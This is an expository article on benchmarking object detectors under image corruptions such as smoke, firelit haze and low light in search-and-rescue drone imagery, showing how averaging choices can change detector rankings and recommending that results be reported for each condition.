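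These results are more than five years old, and the providers may have replaced their models since, so they aren't a reliable basis for choosing between today's services. A later benchmark, *OODFace* (2024), tests 19 models and three commercial services in 30 difficult scenarios and also finds them vulnerable. But it tests face recognition, which identifies whose face it is after detection, so it can't show whether the detection results still hold.

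### People in drone images

The second study, by Vinaykumar and Kamasani, is newer and reports the actual scores for every condition. Its benchmark has nine corruptions based on floods, wildfires, storms and the dust after an earthquake. Most follow a physical model of how light behaves. The three hazes, for example, let through only part of the light from the scene and replace the rest with the colour of the haze. At the highest severity, grey smoke lets through 25% of the light, brown dust 24% and orange firelit haze 58%. Firelit haze also shifts the whole picture toward red. The most severe low-light setting keeps 4.5% of the light and adds sensor noise, which corresponds to a dim dusk rather than full darkness.

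They trained three detectors themselves, starting from versions already trained on COCO:

- Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them.
- YOLOv11 predicts all its boxes in a single pass.
- RT-DETR uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

The detectors were trained without corrupted images. Each detector's confidence threshold was the one that gave the best balance of precision and recall on clean validation images, and it stayed the same in every condition. The recall figures therefore describe each detector at one operating point, as a rescue team would use it. On SARD, the thresholds were 0.96 for Faster R-CNN, 0.60 for RT-DETR and 0.30 for YOLOv11.

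The SARD test set has 862 images with 1,097 people. The next table gives recall and mAP50 at the highest severity. Each average in the last row is the plain mean of the nine values above it and does not appear in the paper.

| Corruption, severity 3 | Faster R-CNN recall | RT-DETR recall | YOLOv11 recall | Faster R-CNN mAP50 | RT-DETR mAP50 | YOLOv11 mAP50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 0.879 | 0.888 | 0.891 | 0.896 | 0.929 | 0.928 |
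| Rain | 0.778 | 0.840 | 0.855 | 0.836 | 0.915 | 0.920 |
| Glare on water | 0.629 | 0.646 | 0.666 | 0.609 | 0.653 | 0.686 |
| Standing water | 0.489 | 0.459 | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.560 | 0.575 |
| Motion blur | 0.398 | 0.329 | 0.478 | 0.505 | 0.430 | 0.629 |
| Smoke | 0.303 | 0.319 | 0.391 | 0.402 | 0.486 | 0.573 |
| Firelit haze | 0.407 | 0.118 | 0.099 | 0.507 | 0.251 | 0.222 |
| Muddy water | 0.180 | 0.074 | 0.191 | 0.264 | 0.144 | 0.408 |
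| Dust | 0.160 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.242 | 0.111 | 0.114 |
| Low light | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Mean of the nine corruptions | 0.372 | 0.315 | 0.359 | 0.433 | 0.395 | 0.459 |

YOLOv11's recall ranges from 0.855 in rain to zero in low light. The average, 0.359, is close to its recall in smoke but far from its recall in most other conditions.

Faster R-CNN and YOLOv11 have almost the same average recall, 0.372 and 0.359. But in firelit haze, Faster R-CNN finds about 450 of the 1,097 people and YOLOv11 about 110. That gap in recall is 25 times the gap between the averages, and far larger than the sampling error reported in the paper. YOLOv11's small leads under six other corruptions, the largest being 0.088 in smoke, offset most of it in the average.

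### Does the pattern depend on the threshold?

Some of the misses may be correct boxes whose confidence scores fell just below the fixed threshold. mAP50 doesn't depend on that threshold, so it can distinguish these misses from failures to detect the person at all.

By mAP50, the order of the two averages reverses, with YOLOv11 at 0.459 and Faster R-CNN at 0.433. The large gap in firelit haze remains, with Faster R-CNN at 0.507 and YOLOv11 at 0.222. The main finding therefore holds with either measure, since the detectors have similar averages but differ in firelit haze by 0.3 in recall and nearly 0.3 in mAP50.

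Muddy water accounts for much of the reversal. The two detectors have almost the same recall there, 0.180 and 0.191, but YOLOv11 has a much higher mAP50, 0.408 against 0.264. YOLOv11 apparently still draws many correct boxes in muddy water but gives them confidence scores below 0.30. A rescue team that expected floods could lower the threshold to find more people, though it would also get more false alarms. Lowering the threshold would not help in low light, because mAP50, like recall, is practically zero for all three detectors.

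### Differences at milder severities

The detectors differ clearly in low light at the milder severities, even though they all score zero in the table above. The next table shows how much higher Faster R-CNN's recall on SARD is than YOLOv11's under the three corruptions where Faster R-CNN has an advantage.

| Corruption | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firelit haze | 0.111 | 0.294 | 0.308 |
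| Dust | 0.062 | 0.199 | 0.102 |
| Low light | 0.235 | 0.070 | 0.000 |

Both detectors find nearly everyone when a corruption is very mild and no one when it is very strong. The gap between them is widest at an intermediate severity that differs for each corruption, so a test at a single severity can easily miss it. Testing only the strongest low light would suggest that the choice of detector makes no difference in low light, but at the mildest level Faster R-CNN finds 42% of the people and YOLOv11 finds 18%.

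### A second set of drone images

The other dataset, HERIDAL, has 101 test images with 337 people, taken from high above open country. Each image is 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, so a person covers only a tiny part of it. Here the averages are even closer together. Over all 27 conditions (nine corruptions at three severities), the mean recalls of the three detectors lie within 0.007 of each other, and those of Faster R-CNN and YOLOv11 within 0.001. The paper doesn't report these means either, but they follow from its full results:

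| Detector | Mean recall, 27 conditions | Low light, severity 1 | Firelit haze, severity 3 | Smoke, severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.376 | 0.451 | 0.401 | 0.148 |
| YOLOv11 | 0.375 | 0.047 | 0.145 | 0.407 |
| RT-DETR | 0.369 | 0.000 | 0.086 | 0.320 |

In the mildest low light, Faster R-CNN finds 152 of the 337 people, YOLOv11 finds 16 and RT-DETR finds none. All three detectors processed the same images, so the images still contained the information needed to find many of these people. In strong smoke the order is reversed, and YOLOv11 finds almost three times as many people as Faster R-CNN. Teams searching at dusk should therefore choose a different detector from teams searching in smoke, but they can't tell this from the mean recall.

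These gaps also appear in mAP50, so they don't come from the thresholds. Averaged over the 27 conditions, mAP50 is 0.443 for Faster R-CNN, 0.461 for YOLOv11 and 0.458 for RT-DETR. In the mildest low light, it is 0.537, 0.064 and 0.001, respectively.

Faster R-CNN's advantage in firelit haze appears on both datasets, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one set of pictures. Its cause is unclear. Firelit haze lets through more than twice as much light as smoke, yet YOLOv11's recall on SARD is only 0.099 in firelit haze, against 0.391 in smoke. This suggests that the orange colour does more harm than the loss of contrast. The results for dust support this, because dust reduces contrast about as much as smoke but is brown, and YOLOv11's recall in it is only 0.058. However, Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not test colour separately, and they note that dust also differs from smoke in its patchiness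 and grain. They also trained each detector only once on HERIDAL, so some of the differences there may come from the training run rather than the type of detector.

Some corruptions have very different effects on the two datasets. Under strong rain, recall is 0.778 to 0.855 on SARD but only 0.003 to 0.056 on HERIDAL. Motion blur is also far worse on HERIDAL, where even the mildest level removes almost every detection. This is probably because the effects are larger relative to the people in HERIDAL. The benchmark scales the blur with the image, so at severity 3 it smears each point over 100 pixels on HERIDAL and 16 on SARD, while most people in both datasets are a similar size in pixels. The same problem may also explain the zoom blur results for faces. A finding that a detector works well in rain therefore holds only for a given image size and object size.

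### Do detectors share the same weaknesses?

In the SARD table, the three detectors mostly do well and badly under the same corruptions. Across the nine corruptions, the recalls of RT-DETR and YOLOv11 have a correlation of 0.98. The correlation is 0.91 for Faster R-CNN and YOLOv11, or 0.98 without firelit haze. All three detectors do best in rain and worst in low light.

One can also split the variation among the 27 recall values in that table into parts, as in an analysis of variance:

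| Source of the variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Some corruptions are harder than others for all three detectors | 95% |
| Some detectors are better than others on average | 1% |
| Some detectors do unusually well or badly under particular corruptions | 4% |

Comparing averages captures only the 1%. A buyer would need the 4% to match a detector to a condition, and more than half of it comes from firelit haze. For most of the other corruptions in this test, the choice between the three detectors matters little. Vinaykumar and Kamasani conclude from the low-light results that an agency can't avoid the problem by buying a different vendor's model. Their evidence supports this for these three designs in the strongest low light, but not at the milder levels, where Faster R-CNN has a large advantage.

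Zhang and colleagues' driving results are similar. LW-DETR-M and DEIM-L both do best on clear days and worst in rain at night. LW-DETR-M scores 32 points lower in rain at night than on clear days, while the two detectors never differ by more than 4.2 points in the same condition.

Detectors that differ more in design or training can do worst under different corruptions. On the corrupted Cityscapes images in *GIFT*, an ordinary Faster R-CNN does worst under Gaussian noise, while the paper's own method, which builds on a much larger pretrained network, does worst under zoom blur. The commercial face detection services also differed more from one another than the three drone detectors did. This may be because each company used its own training data and processing steps, while the drone detectors all started from COCO and were then trained on the same images.

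The SARD table doesn't show that darkness is generally more dangerous than rain, because severity levels aren't comparable across corruptions. Low light would look less harmful if its highest severity kept 20% of the light instead of 4.5%. Comparisons between detectors under one corruption are more reliable, because every detector receives the same damaged images.

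## Can the choice of corruptions or of average decide which detector wins?

Either choice can decide which detector wins. In the search-and-rescue results, removing one of the nine corruptions changes which detector has the higher average recall, and so does treating two similar corruptions as one. The two detectors also rank differently by median than by number of wins.

### Removing one corruption

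At the highest severity on SARD, Faster R-CNN has a higher average recall over the nine corruptions than YOLOv11, 0.372 to 0.359. Leaving out firelit haze reverses the order, with YOLOv11 at 0.392 and Faster R-CNN at 0.367. YOLOv11 has the higher recall under six of the nine corruptions, Faster R-CNN has the higher recall in firelit haze and dust, and the two tie in low light.

Firelit haze has so much influence because Faster R-CNN's lead there, 0.308, is slightly larger than YOLOv11's six leads combined, 0.299. Faster R-CNN therefore ranks first in any benchmark built from these nine corruptions that includes firelit haze. The other eight corruptions can form 255 different benchmarks, and YOLOv11 ranks first in 216 of them.

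Vinaykumar and Kamasani had good reason to include firelit haze in a disaster benchmark, but a coastguard would have little reason to. YOLOv11 would also lead if firelit haze stayed in the average but had less than 64% of the weight of each other corruption.

The result is somewhat more stable when the average includes all three severities. Faster R-CNN then leads by 0.573 to 0.543. It still leads without firelit haze, by 0.569 to 0.566, mainly because it does better in mild low light. With both firelit haze and low light excluded, YOLOv11 leads by 0.637 to 0.627.

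### Corruptions that test the same ability

Adding more corruptions reduces the weight of any one unusual result, but this helps only if the new corruptions add information. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers support claims to have the best result, argues that benchmark tasks are rarely independent and that different subsets of them produce different winners.

In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) proposed a way to measure this dependence for image corruptions. Two corruptions overlap if a network that copes well with one tends to cope well with the other. An average that includes both then counts much the same ability twice.

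To compute their score for corruptions *c*₁ and *c*₂, they train three copies of the same image classifier. The standard copy sees only clean images. For the copy *m*₁, half of each training batch has corruption *c*₁, and for *m*₂, half has *c*₂. They then test all three on clean images and on both kinds of damaged image. The robustness *R* of a network to a corruption is its accuracy under that corruption divided by its clean accuracy, and the overlapping score is

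$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\mathrm{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\mathrm{std}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\mathrm{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\mathrm{std}}}\right)\right\}$$

Each fraction divides the benefit of training on the other corruption by the benefit of training on the tested corruption. Suppose the standard network keeps 50% of its accuracy on blurred images, a network trained on blur keeps 90%, and one trained on noise keeps 60%. Training on noise adds 10 points and training on blur adds 40, so the first fraction is 0.25. If the fraction for noise is 0.35, the overlapping score is 0.30. Identical corruptions score 1, and corruptions score 0 if training on either one doesn't help with the other.

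Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, training thirty models over two weeks on one graphics processor. The three kinds of noise overlapped strongly with each other. Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage fine texture, also overlapped strongly. Two different network designs gave very similar results.

They then split ImageNet-C into the eight corruptions with the most overlap and the other seven, and compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with four versions trained to be robust. They also tested two new corruptions that didn't overlap with any in ImageNet-C. One paints over the edges of the picture and the other covers a random square. The table gives corruption errors relative to AlexNet, so lower is better.

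| Training method | Noise, blur and pixelation | Other seven corruptions | Painted border | Covered square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four methods helped more on the overlapping group than on the other corruptions. ANT, which trains on specially generated noise, beats AugMix on the overlapping group but loses to it on the others. ANT has the better overall average because ImageNet-C gives the overlapping group eight fifteenths of the weight. AugMix would have the better average if that group's weight were less than about a third. DeepAugment is the best of the five on ImageNet-C but the worst on both new corruptions, which matters if the camera is likely to have mud on its lens.

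The score takes a lot of computation because it requires training a new network for every corruption, and these results are for classifiers rather than detectors. It can show that corruptions in a benchmark overlap, but it can't determine how much weight blur should get relative to darkness. A follow-up paper, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), uses the score to generate more balanced benchmarks.

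Firelit haze and dust plausibly overlap, though Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not measure overlap between corruptions. Both are warm-coloured hazes, and they are the only two corruptions on which Faster R-CNN beats YOLOv11 at the highest severity. If the two hazes together get the weight of one corruption in the average, YOLOv11 leads by 0.394 to 0.383.

Another sensible grouping gives floods, wildfires, storms and earthquakes a quarter of the weight each. This instead increases Faster R-CNN's lead, to 0.335 against 0.300, because dust is the only earthquake corruption and so gets a full quarter of the weight.

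### Severity levels are not a common scale

The chosen strength of each corruption affects the average much as a weight would. If the benchmark had used the mildest firelit haze and kept the other eight corruptions at their strongest, YOLOv11 would lead by 0.425 to 0.415. The label "severity 3" doesn't prevent this, because the level means something different for every corruption.

Measuring the images does not easily fix the problem. At severity 3, smoke and dust have nearly the same contrast, yet YOLOv11's recall on SARD is 0.391 in smoke and 0.058 in dust. Dust reduced recall more than smoke did in all 18 comparisons across the three detectors, both datasets and three severities. Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest swapping only the colours of the two hazes to test whether colour is the reason.

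In *RobustSpring*, Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025) tried to equalise the severity of 20 corruptions before comparing models, mainly on optical flow (estimating how far each point in a video moves from one frame to the next). They adjusted most corruptions until the structural similarity (SSIM) between the clean and damaged images was about 0.7, where 1 means identical. For noise they used about 0.2, because SSIM reacts more strongly to noise than to blur. They checked the visual match in a small user study.

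The corruptions still differed greatly in difficulty. Oversaturated colours changed the estimates of one model, SEA-RAFT, by 0.16 pixels on average, and rain changed them by 16.73 pixels, although the two corruptions had similar SSIM values (0.72 and 0.70, respectively). Michaelis and colleagues found something similar for detectors in 2019. Across the corruptions of PASCAL VOC, SSIM correlated at only 0.48 with the share of AP that Faster R-CNN kept.

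Becker and colleagues propose keeping the existing levels and publishing a measured strength next to each. Their 2026 taxonomy also sorts every kind of damage by its cause (the environment, the lens and sensor, the image processing, or the transfer of data) and its visible effect (such as noise, blur or a colour shift). Combining the two gives twelve groups, which cover 59 kinds of damage from three earlier collections.

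Becker and colleagues report three measures of corruption strength because no single one is enough. For example, two of the collections include a corruption called Gaussian blur. At level 3, the ImageNet-C version is stronger by peak signal-to-noise ratio (22.9 decibels against 27.4) and by LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate visible difference, but the other version is stronger by SSIM. Becker and colleagues say these measures describe the damage and do not predict how hard detection will be.

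Giving each of the taxonomy's groups equal weight could help with overlap between corruptions. The 15 ImageNet-C corruptions fall into eight groups. Two of these, noise and blur, contain seven of the corruptions, so their combined weight would drop from nearly half to a quarter. The taxonomy paper doesn't propose such an average, and equal weights for groups would be as arbitrary as equal weights for corruptions.

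### Mean, median, worst case and pairwise wins

Researchers who distrust the mean have several alternatives. The next table applies some of them to the recalls on SARD at the highest severity.

| Summary of the nine corruptions | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.372 | 0.315 | 0.359 |
| Mean without firelit haze | 0.367 | 0.340 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.398 | 0.319 | 0.391 |
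| Worst | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Second worst | 0.160 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| Rivals beaten under more corruptions than not | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The median is the middle value, so one extreme result hardly affects it. It can still be misleading, because each detector's median may come from a different condition. Faster R-CNN's median is its recall in motion blur, and YOLOv11's is its recall in smoke. Faster R-CNN has the higher median, although YOLOv11 beats it in both conditions. A detector's median over nine corruptions also would not change if its four worst recalls all fell to zero.

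The worst-case score is the natural choice where one failure is unacceptable. Here it correctly shows that none of the three detectors works in the strongest low light, but it can't rank them because they all fail. It also depends heavily on how extreme a condition the designer included.

Pairwise methods count the corruptions under which each detector beats each rival. YOLOv11 beats Faster R-CNN by six to two and RT-DETR by seven to one, and Faster R-CNN beats RT-DETR by five to three. This ranks YOLOv11 first, Faster R-CNN second and RT-DETR third.

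Such counts can also produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Schulze method, a voting system, resolves this by comparing chains of wins. A chain from A to C through B is as strong as its weakest win, and A ranks above C if the strongest chain from A to C is stronger than any chain back. The method ignores the size of each lead, so YOLOv11's lead of 0.006 in standing water counts as much as Faster R-CNN's lead of 0.308 in firelit haze.

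Oei and colleagues ranked nine optical-flow models by mean, median and the Schulze voting method. The score for each corruption is the average distance, in pixels, between a model's estimates on clean and damaged video, so lower is better. The last column ranks the models by their largest error under any corruption. The paper reports this error but does not rank the models by it.

| Model | Mean | Median | Schulze | Worst corruption |
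|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-RAFT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| GMFlow | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| MS-RAFT+ | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| FlowFormer | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| GMA | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| SPyNet | 6 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| RAFT | 7 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| FlowNet2 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| PWCNet | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 |

FlowNet2 ranks anywhere between third and last. Its errors are small under most corruptions but reach 64 pixels in rain and 40 in snow, which together account for about three quarters of its total error. Without rain and snow, it would have the second-best mean. The *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) paper, which recommends voting rules for language benchmarks, warns of the opposite case, in which a system ranks first only because of a few outlying tasks. The danger is greater for errors in pixels, which have no upper limit, than for recall or AP, which can't fall below zero.

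SEA-RAFT and GMFlow have almost the same mean error, 2.96 and 2.98 pixels. SEA-RAFT is better under 14 of the 20 corruptions, but its largest error is 16.7 pixels, compared with 8.6 for GMFlow. SEA-RAFT ranks first in all three of Oei and colleagues' rankings, but someone who needed to limit the worst error would choose GMFlow. Oei and colleagues publish all three rankings and suggest the median as a quick approximation to Schulze, which has to be recomputed for every model whenever a new one is added.

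A benchmark that uses AP must also choose whether to average the AP of each condition or compute AP once over all the images together, as Han and colleagues did for damaged laser scans. The two results can differ a lot. Suppose a detector finds both people in a clear image with a confidence of 0.6. In an image with glare, it misses both people and raises two false alarms with a confidence of 0.9. Its AP is 1 in the clear image and 0 in glare, so the average is 0.5. If the detections from both images are ranked together by confidence, the false alarms come first and the AP is 0.25. In practice, the strongest glare on SARD raised Faster R-CNN's false alarms from 33 to 655.

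### How a relative score can mislead

Because rPC is a share of the clean score, it rises if the clean score falls faster than the corrupted one.

Michaelis and colleagues' stylized training had exactly this effect on COCO:

| Training images | Clean AP | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Stylized | 21.5 | 14.1 | 65.6% |
| Both | 34.6 | 20.4 | 58.9% |

Training on stylized images alone raised rPC by 15 points, even though the clean score fell by 41% and the corrupted score by 23%. This detector ranks first of the three by rPC and last by mPC. The detector trained on both clean and stylized images scores highest on corrupted images.

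On real street scenes, the stylized detector kept 100.5% of its clear-weather score in rain, while the ordinary one kept 99.3%. But in rain the stylized detector scored 21.0 and the ordinary one scored 27.6. A detector that found almost nothing in any weather could also have an rPC of 100%.

In *COD10K-C*, a newer benchmark for camouflaged objects, RobustCODLite keeps 92.3% of its clean score on damaged images and SINet-v2 keeps 87.7%. SINet-v2 still has the slightly better average on those images, 0.644 against 0.632 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper treats the higher share as a sign of RobustCODLite's resilience, which fairly describes how little it declines, but a smaller decline doesn't help a user if the other model still finds more.

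### The case for a single score

Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by mPC to track progress over the years, and a fixed average works well for that. Most of its arbitrary choices stay the same from year to year, so a large rise in mPC probably means that detectors have improved under many corruptions.

A single score is also hard to avoid in large searches. A developer who compares 1,000 training settings on 75 conditions gets 75,000 scores, and a program that chooses settings automatically needs one number to maximise. The developer can use the mean to pick a few candidates, then read their results on each condition.

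Unless the score is fixed in advance, a seller of either Faster R-CNN or YOLOv11 could find a respectable summary of the SARD results that ranks its own product first.

### Does any summary avoid the problem?

Economists have studied a closely related question since the 1950s, when Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can have every property one would want. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply his theorem to benchmarks. In the case of detectors, each condition acts as a voter that ranks the detectors from best to worst. With at least three detectors and two conditions, no rule that uses only these rankings can always do all of the following:

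- produce a complete order without circles
- rank A above B if A is better in every condition
- prevent any one condition from always deciding the result
- rank A and B in the same order regardless of how a third detector performs

These failures are common in real data. Gordienko and colleagues examined a language model benchmark covering 57 subjects, treating measures such as accuracy and speed as the voters, and found circles in 51 of the subjects. Ranking by average position avoids circles, but in 44 subjects, adding one more model changed the order of the models already ranked.

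The theorem allows for every possible set of rankings, but real rankings may be more regular. They are single-peaked if the detectors can be placed in a line so that, under each condition, one detector ranks first and the others rank lower the further they are from it on either side. Majority comparisons then produce no cycles. Gordienko and colleagues found that this pattern held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tested.

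The three detectors that Michaelis and colleagues tested in fog also fit this pattern, and the one trained on both kinds of image falls in the middle of the line. Different densities of one corruption may often behave this way, but there is less reason to expect it from a mixture of blur, darkness and rain.

An ordinary mean escapes Arrow's theorem because it uses the sizes of the differences between detectors' scores as well as their order. It never ranks detectors in a cycle, and a third detector can't affect the comparison between two others. But it counts a point of recall in smoke the same as a point in the dark, and only the detector's planned use can justify that.

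The remaining option is to leave some detectors unranked. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) does this for the algorithms that train models, ranking one above another only where the evidence is consistent. A strict version for detectors would rank A above B only if A is at least as good in every condition and better in at least one. In the fog tests, this rule ranks the detector trained on both kinds of image above the other two but doesn't rank those two against each other. On SARD at the highest severity, no detector ranks above any other. Even RT-DETR, which has the lowest mean and median, scores higher than YOLOv11 in firelit haze, by 0.118 to 0.099.

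## What should be reported for each condition?

A separate AP score for each condition is better than one average, but it doesn't describe performance at the one confidence threshold that a detector uses in the field. It also combines missed objects with false alarms, and small objects with large ones. A useful report therefore gives several other numbers alongside the AP for each condition.

### Recall at a fixed threshold

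The most important addition is recall at the threshold the system will use. Vinaykumar and Kamasani never tuned their thresholds for each condition, because a drone crew has to set the threshold before the flight and has no labelled images of the smoke it will meet. Tuning for each condition would have given results that no crew could obtain, and one detector might have looked more robust than another only because it gained more from the tuning.

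AP belongs beside recall because, as with muddy water on SARD, it helps to show whether a detector misses people altogether or only gives their boxes scores below the threshold. These results from HERIDAL include an example of each:

| Condition | Detector | Recall | mAP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, severity 2 | RT-DETR | 0.217 | 0.497 |
| Rain, severity 2 | YOLOv11 | 0.341 | 0.474 |
| Low light, severity 1 | RT-DETR | 0.000 | 0.001 |
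| Low light, severity 1 | YOLOv11 | 0.047 | 0.064 |

In rain, RT-DETR has much lower recall than YOLOv11 but a slightly higher mAP50. Precision can't exceed 1, so the area under the precision-recall curve can't exceed the highest recall on the curve. RT-DETR's mAP50 of 0.497 therefore means that it finds at least about half of the people at some lower threshold. Its threshold of 0.65 is too high for this rain. In low light, its recall and mAP50 are both practically zero, so no threshold would make it useful.

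Reporting mAP50 alone would also mislead. RT-DETR finds only about one person in five at its chosen threshold, but readers could take its mAP50 of 0.497 as a sign of a mediocre but usable detector.

### Missed objects leave no trace

When these detectors fail, their boxes mostly disappear instead of moving to the wrong place. Vinaykumar and Kamasani showed this with a measure they call localisation stability, which is the IoU between a detector's two boxes for the same person in the clean and damaged versions of an image. It excludes anyone the detector missed in either version, so it shows only whether the remaining boxes stayed in place.

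For YOLOv11 on SARD, recall fell from 0.89 on clean images to zero in the worst condition, but stability never fell below 0.78 where any detections remained. In low light, it found 202 people in both the clean and darkened images at the mildest level, 8 at the next and 0 at the last. The other two detectors showed the same pattern on SARD. Motion blur on HERIDAL was an exception. At the mildest level, YOLOv11 still found 34 of the people it had found in the clean images, but stability was only 0.62, which is unsurprising because blur smears a person over a larger area.

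Having an operator check the detector's boxes offers little protection against missed people. The operator can see when a box is in the wrong place, but a frame without boxes looks the same whether nobody is there or the detector can't find anybody in the dark.

Confidence scores don't reveal these failures either. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime street scenes and tested them in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between the confidence scores and the share of boxes that are correct. For YOLOv8n, a small detector, this error was 0.016 on clear days and 0.014 at night, although mAP50 fell by 57.5%. Missed objects don't affect calibration error because it covers only the boxes that a detector draws. *Self-Aware Object Detection via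 Degradation Manifolds* describes a similar weakness in warning systems that rely on the uncertainty of the detections in an image, because a badly damaged image may produce few detections or none.

Misses can greatly outnumber other errors when conditions change. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) cites a 2023 test in which a Faster R-CNN trained on one driving dataset was run on another. With a lenient IoU threshold of 0.1, the detector missed 58.1% of the objects, while 13.2% of its boxes were wrong.

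### False alarms

Sun glare on water makes a detector miss people, but it also produces many false alarms. At the highest severity on SARD, Faster R-CNN's false alarms rose from 33 to 655 over the 862 test images, and its precision fell from 0.967 to 0.513, so almost half of its boxes were wrong. Yet its recall of 0.629 was its second highest among the nine corruptions at that severity. A report that gave only recall would therefore present glare as one of the milder conditions.

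Precision also depends on how many people the images contain. SARD has 1.3 people per test image because actors staged the scenes, while most frames from a real search are empty. Suppose that one frame in 1,000 shows a person and that empty frames cause false alarms at the same rate as SARD's images. In strong glare, Faster R-CNN would then raise about 760 false alarms for every 1,000 frames, and fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be real, compared with about one in 45 in clear conditions. False alarms per image should therefore be reported too, because they are a better guide to an operator's workload than precision.

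Recall is hard to interpret without the number of false alarms per image, because a lower threshold can raise both. Taylor and colleagues measured this tradeoff for YOLOv8x, a large detector that they left unchanged. They aimed to miss no more than 20% of the objects in an image on average. On the driving dataset BDD100K, a threshold that they had set on clear days missed 28% to 36% at night. Separate thresholds for the night conditions met the goal, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to brake for each one. A table that left out the false alarms would show only that the detector finds 80% of objects at night.

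### Object size and class

Recall and AP usually cover objects of all sizes together, but image damage often makes small objects harder to detect than large ones. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that search for whatever a user describes in words. On pixelated COCO images, these detectors kept a larger share of their score on undamaged images for objects of at least 96 × 96 pixels than for those of at most 32 × 32. Across classes, the share they kept correlated with average object size (0.52) but almost not at all with how often the class appears in the dataset.

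A test set with many large objects can make a detector look robust. Pathak and colleagues tested detectors on COCO and on ODinW-13, a group of 13 datasets. About 10% of the objects in ODinW-13 are in the smallest size range, compared with about 42% in COCO. Under strong pixelation, the detectors kept about 60% of their score on clean images on ODinW-13, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO. ODinW-13 also has more pictures with a single object, which these detectors handle well, so object size may not explain the whole difference.

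Not every test finds that small objects suffer more. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tests detectors that look for drones in simulated fog. The standard detector lost 96.0% of its score for small drones and 97.5% for large ones, but losses that close to total leave little room for a difference between sizes. A second detector, whose training included fog, lost 86.8% for small drones and 76.9% for large ones, although the paper doesn't describe that gap as disproportionate. The effect of size probably depends on the kind and strength of the damage, so a report should break results down by size within each condition.

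Such a breakdown can also show an improvement that the overall score hides. In *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026), a higher image resolution produced a statistically significant gain in AP for small objects but hardly changed the overall mAP.

However, each size group needs enough objects to measure recall reliably. By COCO's size definitions, SARD's test set has 155 small, 789 medium and 153 large people. HERIDAL's has 327 medium people but only five small and five large, so recall for its small people alone would mean almost nothing.

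Results can differ even more between classes than between object sizes. In Mahin and colleagues' tests of five detectors, Faster R-CNN kept the highest share of its clear-day mAP50, an average of 80% across fog, rain, snow and night, which counts as "moderately robust" under their guideline. But its AP50 for buses fell from 0.51 on clear days to 0.10 at night.

Object counts also matter here. The night images contain 57 buses and only 22 trucks, and Faster R-CNN found nine of the trucks. Even if each truck were an independent trial, a 95% interval for truck recall would run from about 0.23 to 0.61.

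The detector may also have labelled some of the missing buses as trucks. Scoring buses and trucks separately counts each of these errors as a missed bus and a false truck, even though a car that brakes for the "truck" still avoids the bus. Taylor and colleagues put all vehicles into one group for this reason. A report should state whether it groups classes, and grouped recall is usually more relevant to safety.

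### Five items and their origin

Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend that a report on a search-and-rescue detector include at least the following:

1. recall in each named condition, such as night, smoke, dust, flood water and rain, at the one threshold that the system will use
2. a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, such as mAP50
3. for blur, rain and similar effects, the size of the images and of the people in them, in pixels
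4. precision in each condition
5. for any attempt to make the detector more robust, the effect on all the conditions and on real images

The fifth item guards against changes that improve detection in one condition but worsen it in others. When the researchers trained RT-DETR further on darkened images, it began to find a few people in the strongest low light, but its recall fell by an average of 0.043 across the 24 damaged conditions that did not involve darkness.

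The practice goes back to model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works. Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), mainly so that buyers could see whether a model makes more errors for some groups of people than for others. Researchers call such a breakdown a disaggregated evaluation. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) explains that a card should also cover the equipment and the environment, and give results for each factor and for combinations of factors, such as a flood at night for a drone. Vinaykumar and Kamasani applied their corruptions only one at a time, so even their detailed results don't cover that case.

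*EvalCards* (2025) criticises model cards because their guidance focuses on traditional machine learning and predates today's general-purpose AI models. This matters less for an object detector with one narrow task. For search and rescue, the main obstacle was that nobody had measured performance in disaster conditions, so developers had no such results to put in the card.

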